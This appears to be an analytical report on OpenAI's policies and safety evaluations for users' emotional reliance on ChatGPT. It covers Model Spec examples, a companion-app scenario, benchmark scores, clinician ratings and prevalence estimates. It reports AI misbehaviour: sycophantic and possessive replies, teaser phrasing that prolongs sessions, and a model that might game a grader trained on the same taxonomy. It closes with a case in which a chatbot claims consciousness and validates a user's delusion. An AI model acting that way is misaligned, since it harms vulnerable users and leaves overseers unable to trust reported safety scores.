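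The examples show that the right response depends on the user's state. If a man calmly writes that newscasters can read his thoughts, the assistant may explore the idea with him and ask about times when the broadcast didn't match his thoughts. If he adds that this is stressing him, the same reply has "minor issues" because it ignores his distress, and the assistant should suggest a clinician or someone he trusts. In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The assistant should encourage rest instead of searching for tickets, although the request would be harmless from almost anyone else.

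OpenAI claimed that the October update made "some of our longstanding goals more explicit." This is partly true, but the main change was the rule's rank in the Model Spec. The breakup example, in which the assistant declines to decide for the user, follows the approach to personal decisions that the company announced in August. OpenAI had also published research on attachment in March, but it did not yet use that work in launch decisions, so the goal had little force then.

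That rank is surprising because OpenAI wrote in the February and April versions that it preferred to put rules at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic, and reserved the top level mostly for dangers such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Harm to a user's friendships doesn't fit easily on that list, and the evidence that chatbots cause it is still mixed. The best argument for a root rule is that the people it is meant for, who already prefer ChatGPT to everyone else, are more likely than most to turn off a setting that users can change.

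### The reply to a user who prefers AI

The October post contains a longer example of the desired behavior. A user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. OpenAI did not label the parts of the model's reply with rules, but they correspond fairly well to the October text:

| What the reply does | Closest rule |
|---|---|
| Thanks the user and is glad they enjoy the conversations | Acknowledge the user's feelings |
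| Explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them" | Support the user's connection to the wider world |
| Points out that people can surprise, challenge and care in ways that go beyond a screen | Do not undermine the desire for human relationships |
| Offers to talk "anytime", but adds that the user deserves connection with others | Give warmth without becoming exclusive |
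| Asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better than talking to people | Explore what the user is experiencing |

The second and third parts follow the new section most clearly. They disagree with the user's preference without scolding, so they also follow the rule against sycophancy. The first and fourth come closer to breaking the new section's guidance. In the Model Spec, the bad reply to a lonely user includes assurances that the assistant is always there and that talking to the user makes it happy. The approved reply contains milder versions of both. The two replies differ mostly in degree, along with the reminder about other people, and a model could easily drift from one to the other over a long conversation.

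The closing question keeps the conversation going for good reason. If the user answers that people always judge her, ChatGPT can help with that, while a lecture about friendship might just end the exchange. Under OpenAI's rule on mental health, the assistant should also help users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation."

But this question prompts the user to list ways a chatbot is better than people, which could strengthen the preference that the rest of the reply is meant to soften. The Model Spec has a better question for a user who wants to stop talking to all their friends. The approved reply is to ask whether they have thought about telling those friends how they feel, or about talking to someone else they trust. That also continues the conversation, but it directs the user's attention to other people. OpenAI could have ended its example similarly, perhaps by asking whether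 the user had ever found a person easy to talk to.

The example also stops after one reply. A reply twenty messages later would be more revealing, when the user has explained why people are disappointing and still wants to talk.

### The promise on revenue and time

The section "No other objectives", from September 2025, deals with OpenAI's motives. In its 2026 account, OpenAI describes a commitment to optimize the model's responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site." Training the model to prolong sessions for their own sake would break this commitment, but OpenAI could still reward patient tutoring, even if students stayed longer as a result.

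The 2026 account relies on the word "non-beneficial" but gives no test for it. An evening of conversation with the model may comfort a widower and also keep him from calling his daughter. OpenAI would have to decide whether that time benefited him, probably without knowing about the daughter.

The promise is also hard to check from outside. OpenAI places it among commitments that go beyond "directly measurable model behavior" and concern what the company intends when it trains a model. Two models could write the same clingy reply, one because its maker wanted longer sessions and the other by accident. The April update seems to have been closer to an accident. OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings, which measure neither revenue nor time spent, and got a model that people came back to more often. The first half of the promise, to optimize for the user's benefit, is more useful because it would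 rule out rewarding approval at the user's expense.

In March 2026, six months after the promise, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "You’ll never believe…" as one example. Such phrases encourage the user to send another message. OpenAI did not explain how the model came to use them, and training on user preferences could have produced them without anyone wanting longer sessions. The update was consistent with the promise, but the presence of these phrases in a released model shows that intentions aren't enough to prevent them.

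As OpenAI summarizes it, the commitment covers the model's responses. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so the commitment does not clearly extend to notifications, subscription offers or the app's design.

### When someone asks for a devoted companion

Suppose a developer sells an app in which OpenAI's model plays a devoted boyfriend, and an adult woman subscribes because she wants one. The model should follow the developer's instructions and then hers, unless they conflict with a higher-priority rule.

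The October Model Spec explicitly allows for users who see the assistant as a companion, and a developer can give the model a name and an affectionate manner. The model can ask about a user's day and remember her sister's birthday. It can also praise her poems too much if she or the developer explicitly asks for that, because such a request overrides the rule against sycophancy. Sexual content falls under a separate rule.

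Daniel must not tell her that her friends will never understand her, or that she should rely on him instead. A root rule forbids those replies, even if the developer wrote them into his character or she asked for them.

Declarations of love are harder to judge. The rule prohibits the assistant from escalating closeness "proactively", and a woman who asked for a boyfriend has arguably initiated the closeness herself. But in OpenAI's example the user also raises romantic feelings first, and a reply that returns them and suggests an exclusive bond is still a violation. One way to reconcile the two is to treat Daniel as fiction. The Model Spec's honesty rule allows invented statements when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, and on that reading "I love you" is a line in a story she requested. But after six months it may no longer feel like a story to her, and the change may not be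 visible in any single message. None of the four examples involves a requested character, so developers have to guess how the rule applies to one.

The rule also depends on effects that the model mostly can't see. Talking to Daniel might do no harm to the relationships of a housebound woman of 85 whose friends have died, but a great deal to those of a student who cancels plans to talk to him, and both might send the same messages. OpenAI's approved reply to romantic feelings handles this by telling the user that the feelings shouldn't harm her relationships or make her withdraw. This is a sensible first answer, but it relies on the user's own judgment, and she may be the last to notice that she has withdrawn.

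If she does mention canceling plans for him, the Model Spec is clearer that Daniel should encourage her to go. His earlier devotion doesn't change this, because under the April version the assistant may not let its previous messages influence how it interprets higher rules. A model can follow that rule much more easily at the tenth message than at the ten-thousandth, when nearly everything it has written is in the voice of a man who wants her to stay.

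## Emotional reliance as a category of safety testing

On 27 October 2025, the day it published the rule on real-world ties, OpenAI announced that it would test future models for emotional reliance before releasing them, and also for mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, along with hate speech, extremism and personal data.

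### How the test works

The test is the measuring step in OpenAI's process for all sensitive conversations, in which staff define a harm, measure it, retrain the model and measure again. Staff used the same taxonomy to teach the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to check the training, but it limits what a high score can prove.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the first scores for emotional reliance. Staff built the test set of more than 1,000 conversations around cases that existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), such test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns include bad replies from past models. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another language model checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence.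 The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that pass.

OpenAI hasn't published any of these conversations, but one might go like this. A woman has complained for weeks that her friends bore her, and an older model has told her that it understands her better than they do. She now writes that she will skip a friend's birthday to stay home and talk to it. A new model writes the next reply, and it fails if it welcomes her plan. To pass, it has to depart from earlier replies that look like its own, so the test covers the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted after the Raine suit. The test can't show whether the new model would have drifted into giving such replies by itself, because an older model wrote them.

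The not_unsafe metric also sets a low standard, since it requires only that a reply contain no forbidden content. A curt "Please talk to a friend about this" would probably pass, though a lonely person might find it cold and close the app. OpenAI's October post gives what appear to be the same scores, truncated to whole percentages, as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior", which sounds like a higher standard.

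Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain beyond the names of the categories. There are decent reasons to keep the conversations private, because OpenAI modeled them on real ones and a published test can end up in the training data of later models. But OpenAI could have published the grader's instructions and a few invented examples without causing either problem.

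### Three results for one update

OpenAI reported three results for the version of GPT-5 that it released on 3 October:

| Measure | Compared with | Conversations | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not_unsafe score | GPT-5 of 15 August | Over 1,000 hard ones | Automated grader | 0.507 to 0.976 |
| Replies that don't fully comply with the taxonomy | GPT-5 of 15 August | Recent production traffic | Not stated | About 80% fewer |
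| Undesired replies | GPT-4o | Hard ones (n=507) | Clinicians | 42% fewer |

The three results are easier to compare as reductions in bad replies. On the hard test, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of 95%. The same update therefore reduced bad replies by 95%, 80% or 42%, depending on who counted them, where they were counted, and which older model was used for comparison.

The production figure is the best evidence that the update changed something for actual users, because OpenAI did not pick those conversations for their difficulty. It is also based on a stricter definition, under which a reply is bad if it falls short of the taxonomy in any respect. But OpenAI gave no starting rate, just as it gave none for sycophancy in live use. The figure also covers only the conversations that OpenAI's software recognized as showing reliance, so it leaves out replies to someone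 who has given up her friends but never mentions it.

The choice of baseline may also have increased the measured gain. In mid-August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal, and the 15 August version used as the baseline probably includes that change, although the addendum doesn't describe its tone. If so, part of the October model's gain may have come from correcting a change OpenAI had only recently made. The comparison with GPT-4o avoids this problem.

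### How far the clinicians' ratings support the score

The automated grader marked 2.4% of the new model's replies as undesired. If the clinicians had objected to the same share, a 42% reduction would mean they had objected to only about 4% of GPT-4o's replies (2.4 divided by 0.58), in conversations that OpenAI had selected as challenging. That seems far too low. Either the clinicians were stricter than the grader, or they saw harder conversations, or their ratings were very noisy.

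Clinicians agreed in only 71–77% of cases, and partly by chance, so their judgments certainly contained some noise. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that discounts chance, equals (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected from chance. If each clinician objected to a quarter of the replies (an invented figure), *C* is 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%. Kappa is then 0.23 for 71% agreement and 0.39 for 77%. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair", which explains why OpenAI used that word.

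Random disagreement among the clinicians tends to make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose every reply is either good or bad and each clinician misjudges 15% of them at random. Two clinicians then agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), about what OpenAI found. Each would object to 15% of a perfect model's replies. If the new model's true failure rate was the grader's 2.4%, each would object to 16.7% of its replies. A measured reduction of 42% then implies that they objected to 28.8% of GPT-4o's replies, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19.7%, so the true reduction would be 88%.

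So the clinicians' 42% and the grader's much larger improvement could both be accurate. But the calculation assumes that clinicians disagree because they make mistakes. They may instead disagree because some notice faults that others miss, such as a reply that mentions friends as required but otherwise encourages the user to keep talking. In that case, the grader may miss the same faults, and 42% would be closer to the truth. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often the grader and the clinicians agreed on the same replies.

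The sample is also fairly small. The 507 are probably responses, because the figures for the three topics add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses. If half of the 507 came from each model and clinicians objected to 28.8% of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 19% to 59%.

### Prompts that older models had failed

A test built from an older model's failures favors any new model, even one that is no better. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 20 that both fail. If a developer builds a test from A's 100 failures, A scores 0 and B scores 0.80, because B passes 80 of them. The test omits the other 80 prompts that B fails.

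The real test was less lopsided, since the August model passed half of it, but the effect may still be substantial. In a later edition that OpenAI ran in November, its slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored 0.812, and the August version of its everyday chat model, GPT-5 Instant, scored 0.688. The October update was for the chat model, so the reasoning model's lead may come partly from having different weaknesses. But the October chat model scored 0.986, which is much harder to explain without the retraining.

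Training a model on the same taxonomy used to grade it creates another difficulty, because the model may score well without understanding emotional reliance. It could learn that replies to affectionate users should contain a sentence about the value of real people, and a grader using the same taxonomy would probably accept that sentence wherever it appeared. This would matter less if OpenAI had kept the test conversations separate from the training data, but it doesn't mention this for the reliance test. It did disclose such details for other tests in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. There, OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity tests did not overlap with the training set, and that its tests for malicious instructions hidden in outside content came from the same data as the training.

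I would therefore trust the direction of the October result but not its size. The retrained model did better on the hard test, in real traffic and in clinicians' judgment, and these measures have different weaknesses. The jump from 0.507 to 0.976 on the hard test is the least informative of the three results, because OpenAI chose prompts that its models had handled poorly and then trained the new model to follow the same guide it used for grading.

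### Lower scores in GPT-5.1

The next model arrived on 12 November 2025, sixteen days after the announcement. The table gives the reliance scores from three consecutive cards:

| Model | October card | November card | December card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 | |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | | 0.938 |
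| GPT-5 Thinking | | 0.812 | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | | 0.955 |

The August model's score rose by 18 points between the October and November cards, although it was supposedly the same model. The improvement from August to October thus shrank from 47 points to 30 in two weeks. OpenAI had warned that the test might evolve, but it did not explain the difference, which could be due to new conversations or a changed grader. This discrepancy illustrates why *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* calls for reproducible analyses that keep track of versions. Scores are comparable within one card but may not be across cards.

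In the November card, GPT-5.1 Instant had a failure rate of 5.5%, nearly four times the 1.4% of the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a "slight regression". Chance would rarely produce such a gap on a test of about 1,000 conversations. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor, and such a model might well slip into intimacy more easily, though the company did not test that explanation.

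GPT-5.1 Thinking also scored lower than its predecessor on the hard test, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* concluded that both models had become less resistant to emotional dependency. During A/B tests, OpenAI also measured how often each model gave undesired replies to real users who showed signs of reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant again looked worse than the October model, but with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking, however, looked better than GPT-5 Thinking, with high confidence.

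Both results for GPT-5.1 Thinking can be true, because a model may handle ordinary affection better and still do worse in a long conversation that has already gone wrong. If emotional reliance mainly harms a few people with intense attachments, their conversations are probably more like the hard test than like average traffic, so I'd give the lower score more weight than OpenAI did.

### Whether a low score stops a release

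OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 models. It pointed out that GPT-5.1 Instant still scored better than the August version, promised to investigate, and wrote that measurements after launch would inform decisions about further safeguards, such as routing conversations to safer models. But users already had the October version, which did better on this test than GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default. The August comparison is therefore of little use in deciding whether to replace the October version with GPT-5.1 Instant.

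The decision may have been reasonable, because 0.945 is a good score on deliberately difficult conversations and the new model had improved in other respects. But the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 give no minimum score. GPT-5.1 Thinking was released with a score of 0.785, failing more than one in five of the hard conversations, so any minimum was either no higher than that or not binding. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds to block a launch, but in November it treated a worse reliance score as something to work on after release.

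OpenAI does seem to have some requirements, though it applies them with judgment. When GPT-5.2 failed some tests on images related to self-harm, staff examined the failures by hand, attributed them to errors by the automated grader, and concluded that the model met its "safety launch requirements". Checking failures by hand is sensible, since automated graders make mistakes. It also means that a low score doesn't automatically block a launch. If staff examine only disappointing scores, they will miss grading errors in the model's favor.

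In September 2025 OpenAI planned to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. By the November figures, this was an improvement over the August chat model. After 3 October, rerouting would have been worse for emotional reliance, because GPT-5 Thinking failed 18.8% of the hard conversations and the updated chat model failed 1.4%. It would also have been worse for delusions and mania, where GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466 and the chat model 0.944. In its October post, OpenAI mentions only "safer models" as the destination, so it may have changed where it sent these conversations by then.

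With GPT-5.2 in December, the reasoning model largely caught up, its score rising from 0.785 to 0.955. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models improved especially on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but on emotional reliance only the reasoning model improved. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.938, slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant, a difference small enough to be chance. Two months after the October update, the everyday chat model had not returned to 0.986.

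### Later tests

OpenAI continued testing for emotional reliance in 2026, but by September it had changed the measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaces the not_unsafe score with a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare the new scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and conversations have all changed. The scores therefore can't show whether Astra is better than the GPT-5 of October 2025.

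OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and says Astra did as well or better on every safety test. That could still mean no improvement for emotionally attached adults. OpenAI ran the tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so the results reflect how the model itself behaves.

A separate test for users under 18 includes emotional reliance as one of six categories. Astra improved on Sol in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The rules are stricter when the model knows or believes that a user is under 18. It should refuse all romantic roleplay, and it should encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people when it sees signs that the user needs support. A reply from Daniel, the imaginary boyfriend, could therefore pass the adult test but fail the one for teenagers.

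OpenAI now also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests or adds needless, judgmental caveats, and it reports that Astra does this less than earlier models. This check addresses curt replies that pass safety tests because they contain nothing forbidden. But OpenAI's summary doesn't discuss lonely users separately, whom a needless lecture may hurt most.

Simulated conversations with several new turns can show whether a model gets worse as a conversation continues, which a single reply can't. Digital Trends reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those conversations were about self-harm, where the forbidden content is fairly distinct. The result is encouraging for long conversations in general, but a model can follow the self-harm policies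 throughout and still become a little more possessive with every message.

### MentalHealthBench

MentalHealthBench, an open test that OpenAI built with more than 80 experts, covers everyday conversations as well as crises. OpenAI argued that most earlier tests in this field concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations. According to Diario TI, 53.5% of the test's 1,215 conversations are not acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. The users are adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, caregivers and clinicians.

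The grading comes closer than the not_unsafe score to measuring what a good listener does. A model earns or loses points for seeking context, giving practical guidance, being clinically accurate, showing empathy, respecting the user's autonomy, judging urgency, checking beliefs against reality and preventing harm. The curt reply about talking to a friend might avoid harm, but it would score badly because it shows no empathy and includes no questions.

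OpenAI's researchers found that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. Asking for context matters a great deal for emotional reliance. If a man says he talks to ChatGPT every evening, the model can't determine whether the habit is harmless without information about what else he does with his evenings.

MentalHealthBench still can't replace a reliance test. Emotional reliance is not one of the eight qualities that Diario TI lists, so a model's total score could rise while the model became more possessive. Averages hide such differences. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* found that models' mental health scores on HealthBench differed from their overall scores by between −0.034 and +0.047, and a single topic within mental health could differ by more. The mix of topics in MentalHealthBench also does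 not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so a total score can't be used to predict how often real users get a bad reply.

OpenAI also asked 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional or mental health support what they valued in an answer, but only for non-acute conversations. The researchers concluded that these users' views complement professional judgment but can't replace it. Users and clinicians could easily disagree about reliance, because a person who is attached to a chatbot may like being assured of its constant company, while a clinician would mark that answer down.

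The main advantage of MentalHealthBench is that outsiders can read its conversations and criteria, run other companies' models on them, and replace OpenAI's grader with their own. Independent groups such as Transluce have built tests from scratch, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the OpenAI test that produced the scores of 0.507 and 0.976.

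## How many users OpenAI says are attached to ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety tests score the model's replies, so even a perfect result would reveal nothing about how many people are attached to ChatGPT. The company gave an estimate on 27 October 2025, the day it announced the new tests. In a given week, OpenAI wrote, around 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". It published similar estimates for two other groups:

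| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |

The Windows Central article *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes this as the first such disclosure, to its writer's knowledge, by an AI company of OpenAI's size.

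The attachment estimate seems to use a looser standard than OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, which also requires harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT every evening that they love it, but who still has an active social life, could be among the 0.15% without being emotionally reliant. OpenAI did not say whether it applied the full definition when it counted.

### From percentages to people

Sam Altman had announced the figure of 800 million weekly users earlier that month. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Casey Newton multiplied it by OpenAI's percentages to get the numbers of people in the table.

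These numbers can't be added together, because some users show signs of more than one problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three shares and reported a total of nearly three million people. That sum, 0.37% or 2.96 million people, is correct only if nobody belongs to more than one group. If the groups overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million. The real number is somewhere in between, but OpenAI did not publish the overlap needed to calculate it.

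Another error doubled the reported number of suicidal users. In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, Landymore wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's 0.15% comes to 1.2 million. Adding the users attached to ChatGPT to the suicidal users gives 2.4 million.

The share of messages showing attachment is one-fifth of the share of users showing it, which gives a rough idea of how often attached users express their attachment. If OpenAI used the same criteria for both figures, and attached users send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows attachment. If they send five times as many, about one in 25 does. Someone in the 0.15% may therefore use ChatGPT mostly for ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not disclose how many such messages a user has to send to be counted. If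 one is enough, the estimate could include people who are not attached to ChatGPT but once thanked it effusively.

### Counting a rare sign

OpenAI uses software to flag conversations that show the signs in its taxonomy, because it can't interview hundreds of millions of people. The software's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. A detector that flags only statements like "I love you more than my husband" will seldom be wrong but will miss most attached users. Flagging every "You're the best!" would find more of them, along with many people who are just being friendly. OpenAI wrote that it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

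False positives are a bigger problem when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that detects 99% of sick people and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones would probably find the one sick person among 10,000, but it would also flag about 100 healthy people.

The same arithmetic applies to attachment. The next table shows three invented cases, each with a million users, that all produce OpenAI's 0.15%:

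| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly attached | 1,000 (0.10%) | 1,800 (0.18%) | 2,500 (0.25%) |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of other users wrongly flagged | 0.07% | 0.005% | 0.025% |
| Attached users flagged | 800 | 1,440 | 1,250 |
| Other users flagged | 699 | 50 | 249 |
| Reported share | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Precision | 53% | 97% | 83% |
| Truly attached among 800 million | 800,000 | 1.44 million | 2 million |

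In case A, the detector is right about 99.93% of the users who aren't attached, yet little more than half of the users it flags are attached. In case B, it makes almost no false alarms but misses a fifth of the attached users, so the reported share is too low. In case C, it misses half of the attached users. Readers can't tell from the 0.15% alone which case applies, although the true number in C is two and a half times that in A.

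OpenAI could correct for such errors if it knew how large they were. If *r* is the recall and *f* the share of other users wrongly flagged, the true share equals (reported share − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). In case A that is (0.15% − 0.07%)/(80% − 0.07%), or 0.10%. The company published neither rate in its post and did not say whether the 0.15% was the raw share of flagged users or a corrected one.

Precision is fairly easy to measure. If clinicians reviewed a random 400 of the flagged users in case A, they could estimate it to within about five percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the cases that the detector missed. In case A, those are 200 people among nearly a million unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read about 5,000 people's conversations to find one. That would be slow, and it would invade the privacy of thousands of people who show no sign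 of a problem. OpenAI therefore probably knows its precision better than its recall, and the true number of attached users could be well above 1.2 million without the company noticing.

### People who never mention it

Even if OpenAI's software interpreted every conversation perfectly, it would miss a student who turns down every invitation so he can spend his evenings with ChatGPT, but talks to it only about films. To find him, OpenAI would have to ask users about their lives, as it did in its March 2025 survey, and compare their answers with what its software detects. The survey results could still be skewed, because the most attached users may be more or less likely than others to reply.

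The weekly estimate also doesn't measure how long an attachment lasts. If the same people show signs every week, 1.2 million people have a lasting attachment. If each affected person shows signs in only one week out of four, about 4.8 million people are affected over a longer period, most of them perhaps mildly. A brief attachment after a breakup may pass without help, but a pop-up probably won't end one that has lasted a year. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following a sample of flagged accounts for several months, and it could publish only the totals.

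### Whether ChatGPT caused the attachment

Newton asked how far chatbots trigger or worsen the conditions that OpenAI counted. Mental illness was common before ChatGPT existed. He cited figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's 0.15% isn't reassuring by comparison, because the 12.6% covers any serious thoughts of suicide in one age group over a whole year, whereas OpenAI counted explicit signs of planning or intent that users of all ages typed into ChatGPT in one week.

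Attachment to ChatGPT has no comparable background rate, since nobody could be attached to it before its release in November 2022. ChatGPT is therefore trivially part of the cause in every case, but users may have lost other relationships first, which the March 2025 studies couldn't rule out either. A man who lost touch with his friends ten years ago and now talks to ChatGPT every night would look the same in the data as one who dropped his friends for it last spring.

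The 0.07% includes anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT validated their delusions. Some of them were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, and it may have urged some of them to see a doctor. Landymore therefore overstated what the figures show when he called them perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a sycophantic chatbot validates people's delusions.

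### The demand for regular figures

The most specific criticism came from Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024. The day after the estimates appeared, he called them a small step in an opinion article for the *New York Times*, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons needed to show whether anything had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety matters.

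Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, noted that the subtitle of OpenAI's post claimed a 65–80% reduction in inadequate responses. That figure describes the model's replies, not the number of people attached to ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post by Adler, which warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

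OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not showing a trend in October 2025, because it described the estimates as an "initial analysis" and may have had no earlier figure to compare them with. In March it had called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage", according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Studies Emotional Effect of AI Usage Amid Reports of Suicide* (2025), but it had not estimated the share of weekly users who were attached. The excuse gets weaker with time, and Newton hoped for updated data within six months to a year that would show whether the changes to the model had made the harms less common.

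Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how technology affects young people, said that even 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California, thought OpenAI deserved credit for its transparency but doubted that someone in crisis would take in a warning on a screen. Both were commenting on the crisis figures, according to Press.lv's *OpenAI раскрыла долю пользователей с признаками психоза и суицидальных мыслей*, which does not mention attachment.

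Regular figures would be useful only if OpenAI kept its method stable. The company warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. The warning is justified, because in case A, halving the false alarms would reduce the reported share from 0.15% to about 0.115%, nearly a quarter less, even if no user became less attached. A company under pressure to show progress could get the same result by making its detector stricter. The usual remedy is to run the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations and publish both results, so readers can see how much of any change comes from the method.

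The share could also fall because ChatGPT gained casual users. If it grew from 800 million to 900 million weekly users and none of the new users were attached, the same 1.2 million attached users would make up 0.13% of the total instead of 0.15%. A useful report would therefore give the number of attached users as well as the percentage, and separate new users from those who have had an account for a year or more.

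### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second estimate of attachment by the end of November 2026, thirteen months after the first. In its February 2026 update on mental health, it reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages. Multiplying 900 million by the old 0.15% gives 1.35 million attached users, but this assumes that the percentage stayed the same through several new models and the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

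OpenAI has released more about teenagers, but mostly about what they use ChatGPT for and for how long. In July 2026 it wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That would include a teenager who looks up one fact and spends the rest of the week confiding in the chatbot. In October it reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that under 2% of them talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Press coverage of that report includes no estimate of attachment. As in the March 2025 studies, the average can be low even if a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily.

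OpenAI does publish repeated figures on ordinary use. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) analyzes growth by age, inferred gender and country. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports on company data that track types of request over more than two years, in which practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1%. So OpenAI can classify conversations consistently enough to show a trend, at least for common topics. Attachment is harder to measure, because a false-alarm rate of 0.07% barely affects a share of 28.1% but could account for nearly half of a share of 0.15%. Each new estimate should therefore come with wide error margins, but the uncertainty is a poor reason to publish no estimate.

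Some of OpenAI's research on personal use has become public only through a leak. According to an internal document that an employee gave the *New York Times*, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). The 15% is not an attachment figure, despite its resemblance to the 0.15%. Most people who ask ChatGPT how to word a message to an ex are not attached to it. But the document suggests that OpenAI knows more about intimate uses of ChatGPT than it publishes.

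Outside researchers can download some ChatGPT usage data through OpenAI Signals, which OpenAI presents as a way to understand AI's effects on the economy. There is no sign that the data measure attachment. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also announced three years of support for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, where council member David Bickham works, but InfoCom's report does not mention access to ChatGPT data. Researchers could learn a good deal without reading anyone's conversations if OpenAI gave them monthly counts of flagged users, the detector's estimated error rates and a note of each change to the method. But to check whether the flags are correct, they would need to see some conversations, probably from users who had agreed to share them.

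## What outside evidence shows about the models' behavior

People outside OpenAI can't rerun its reliance test, but they can message its models and compare the replies. In December 2025, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London did this with five models, including the original GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant, then five days old. They were studying delusions, but their fictional user had also become dependent on the chatbot, so some of the results are relevant to emotional reliance.

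### Two models continue the same conversation

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) started from a conversation that one of the researchers had with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT site in September 2025. The researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, or roughly 22,000 words, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

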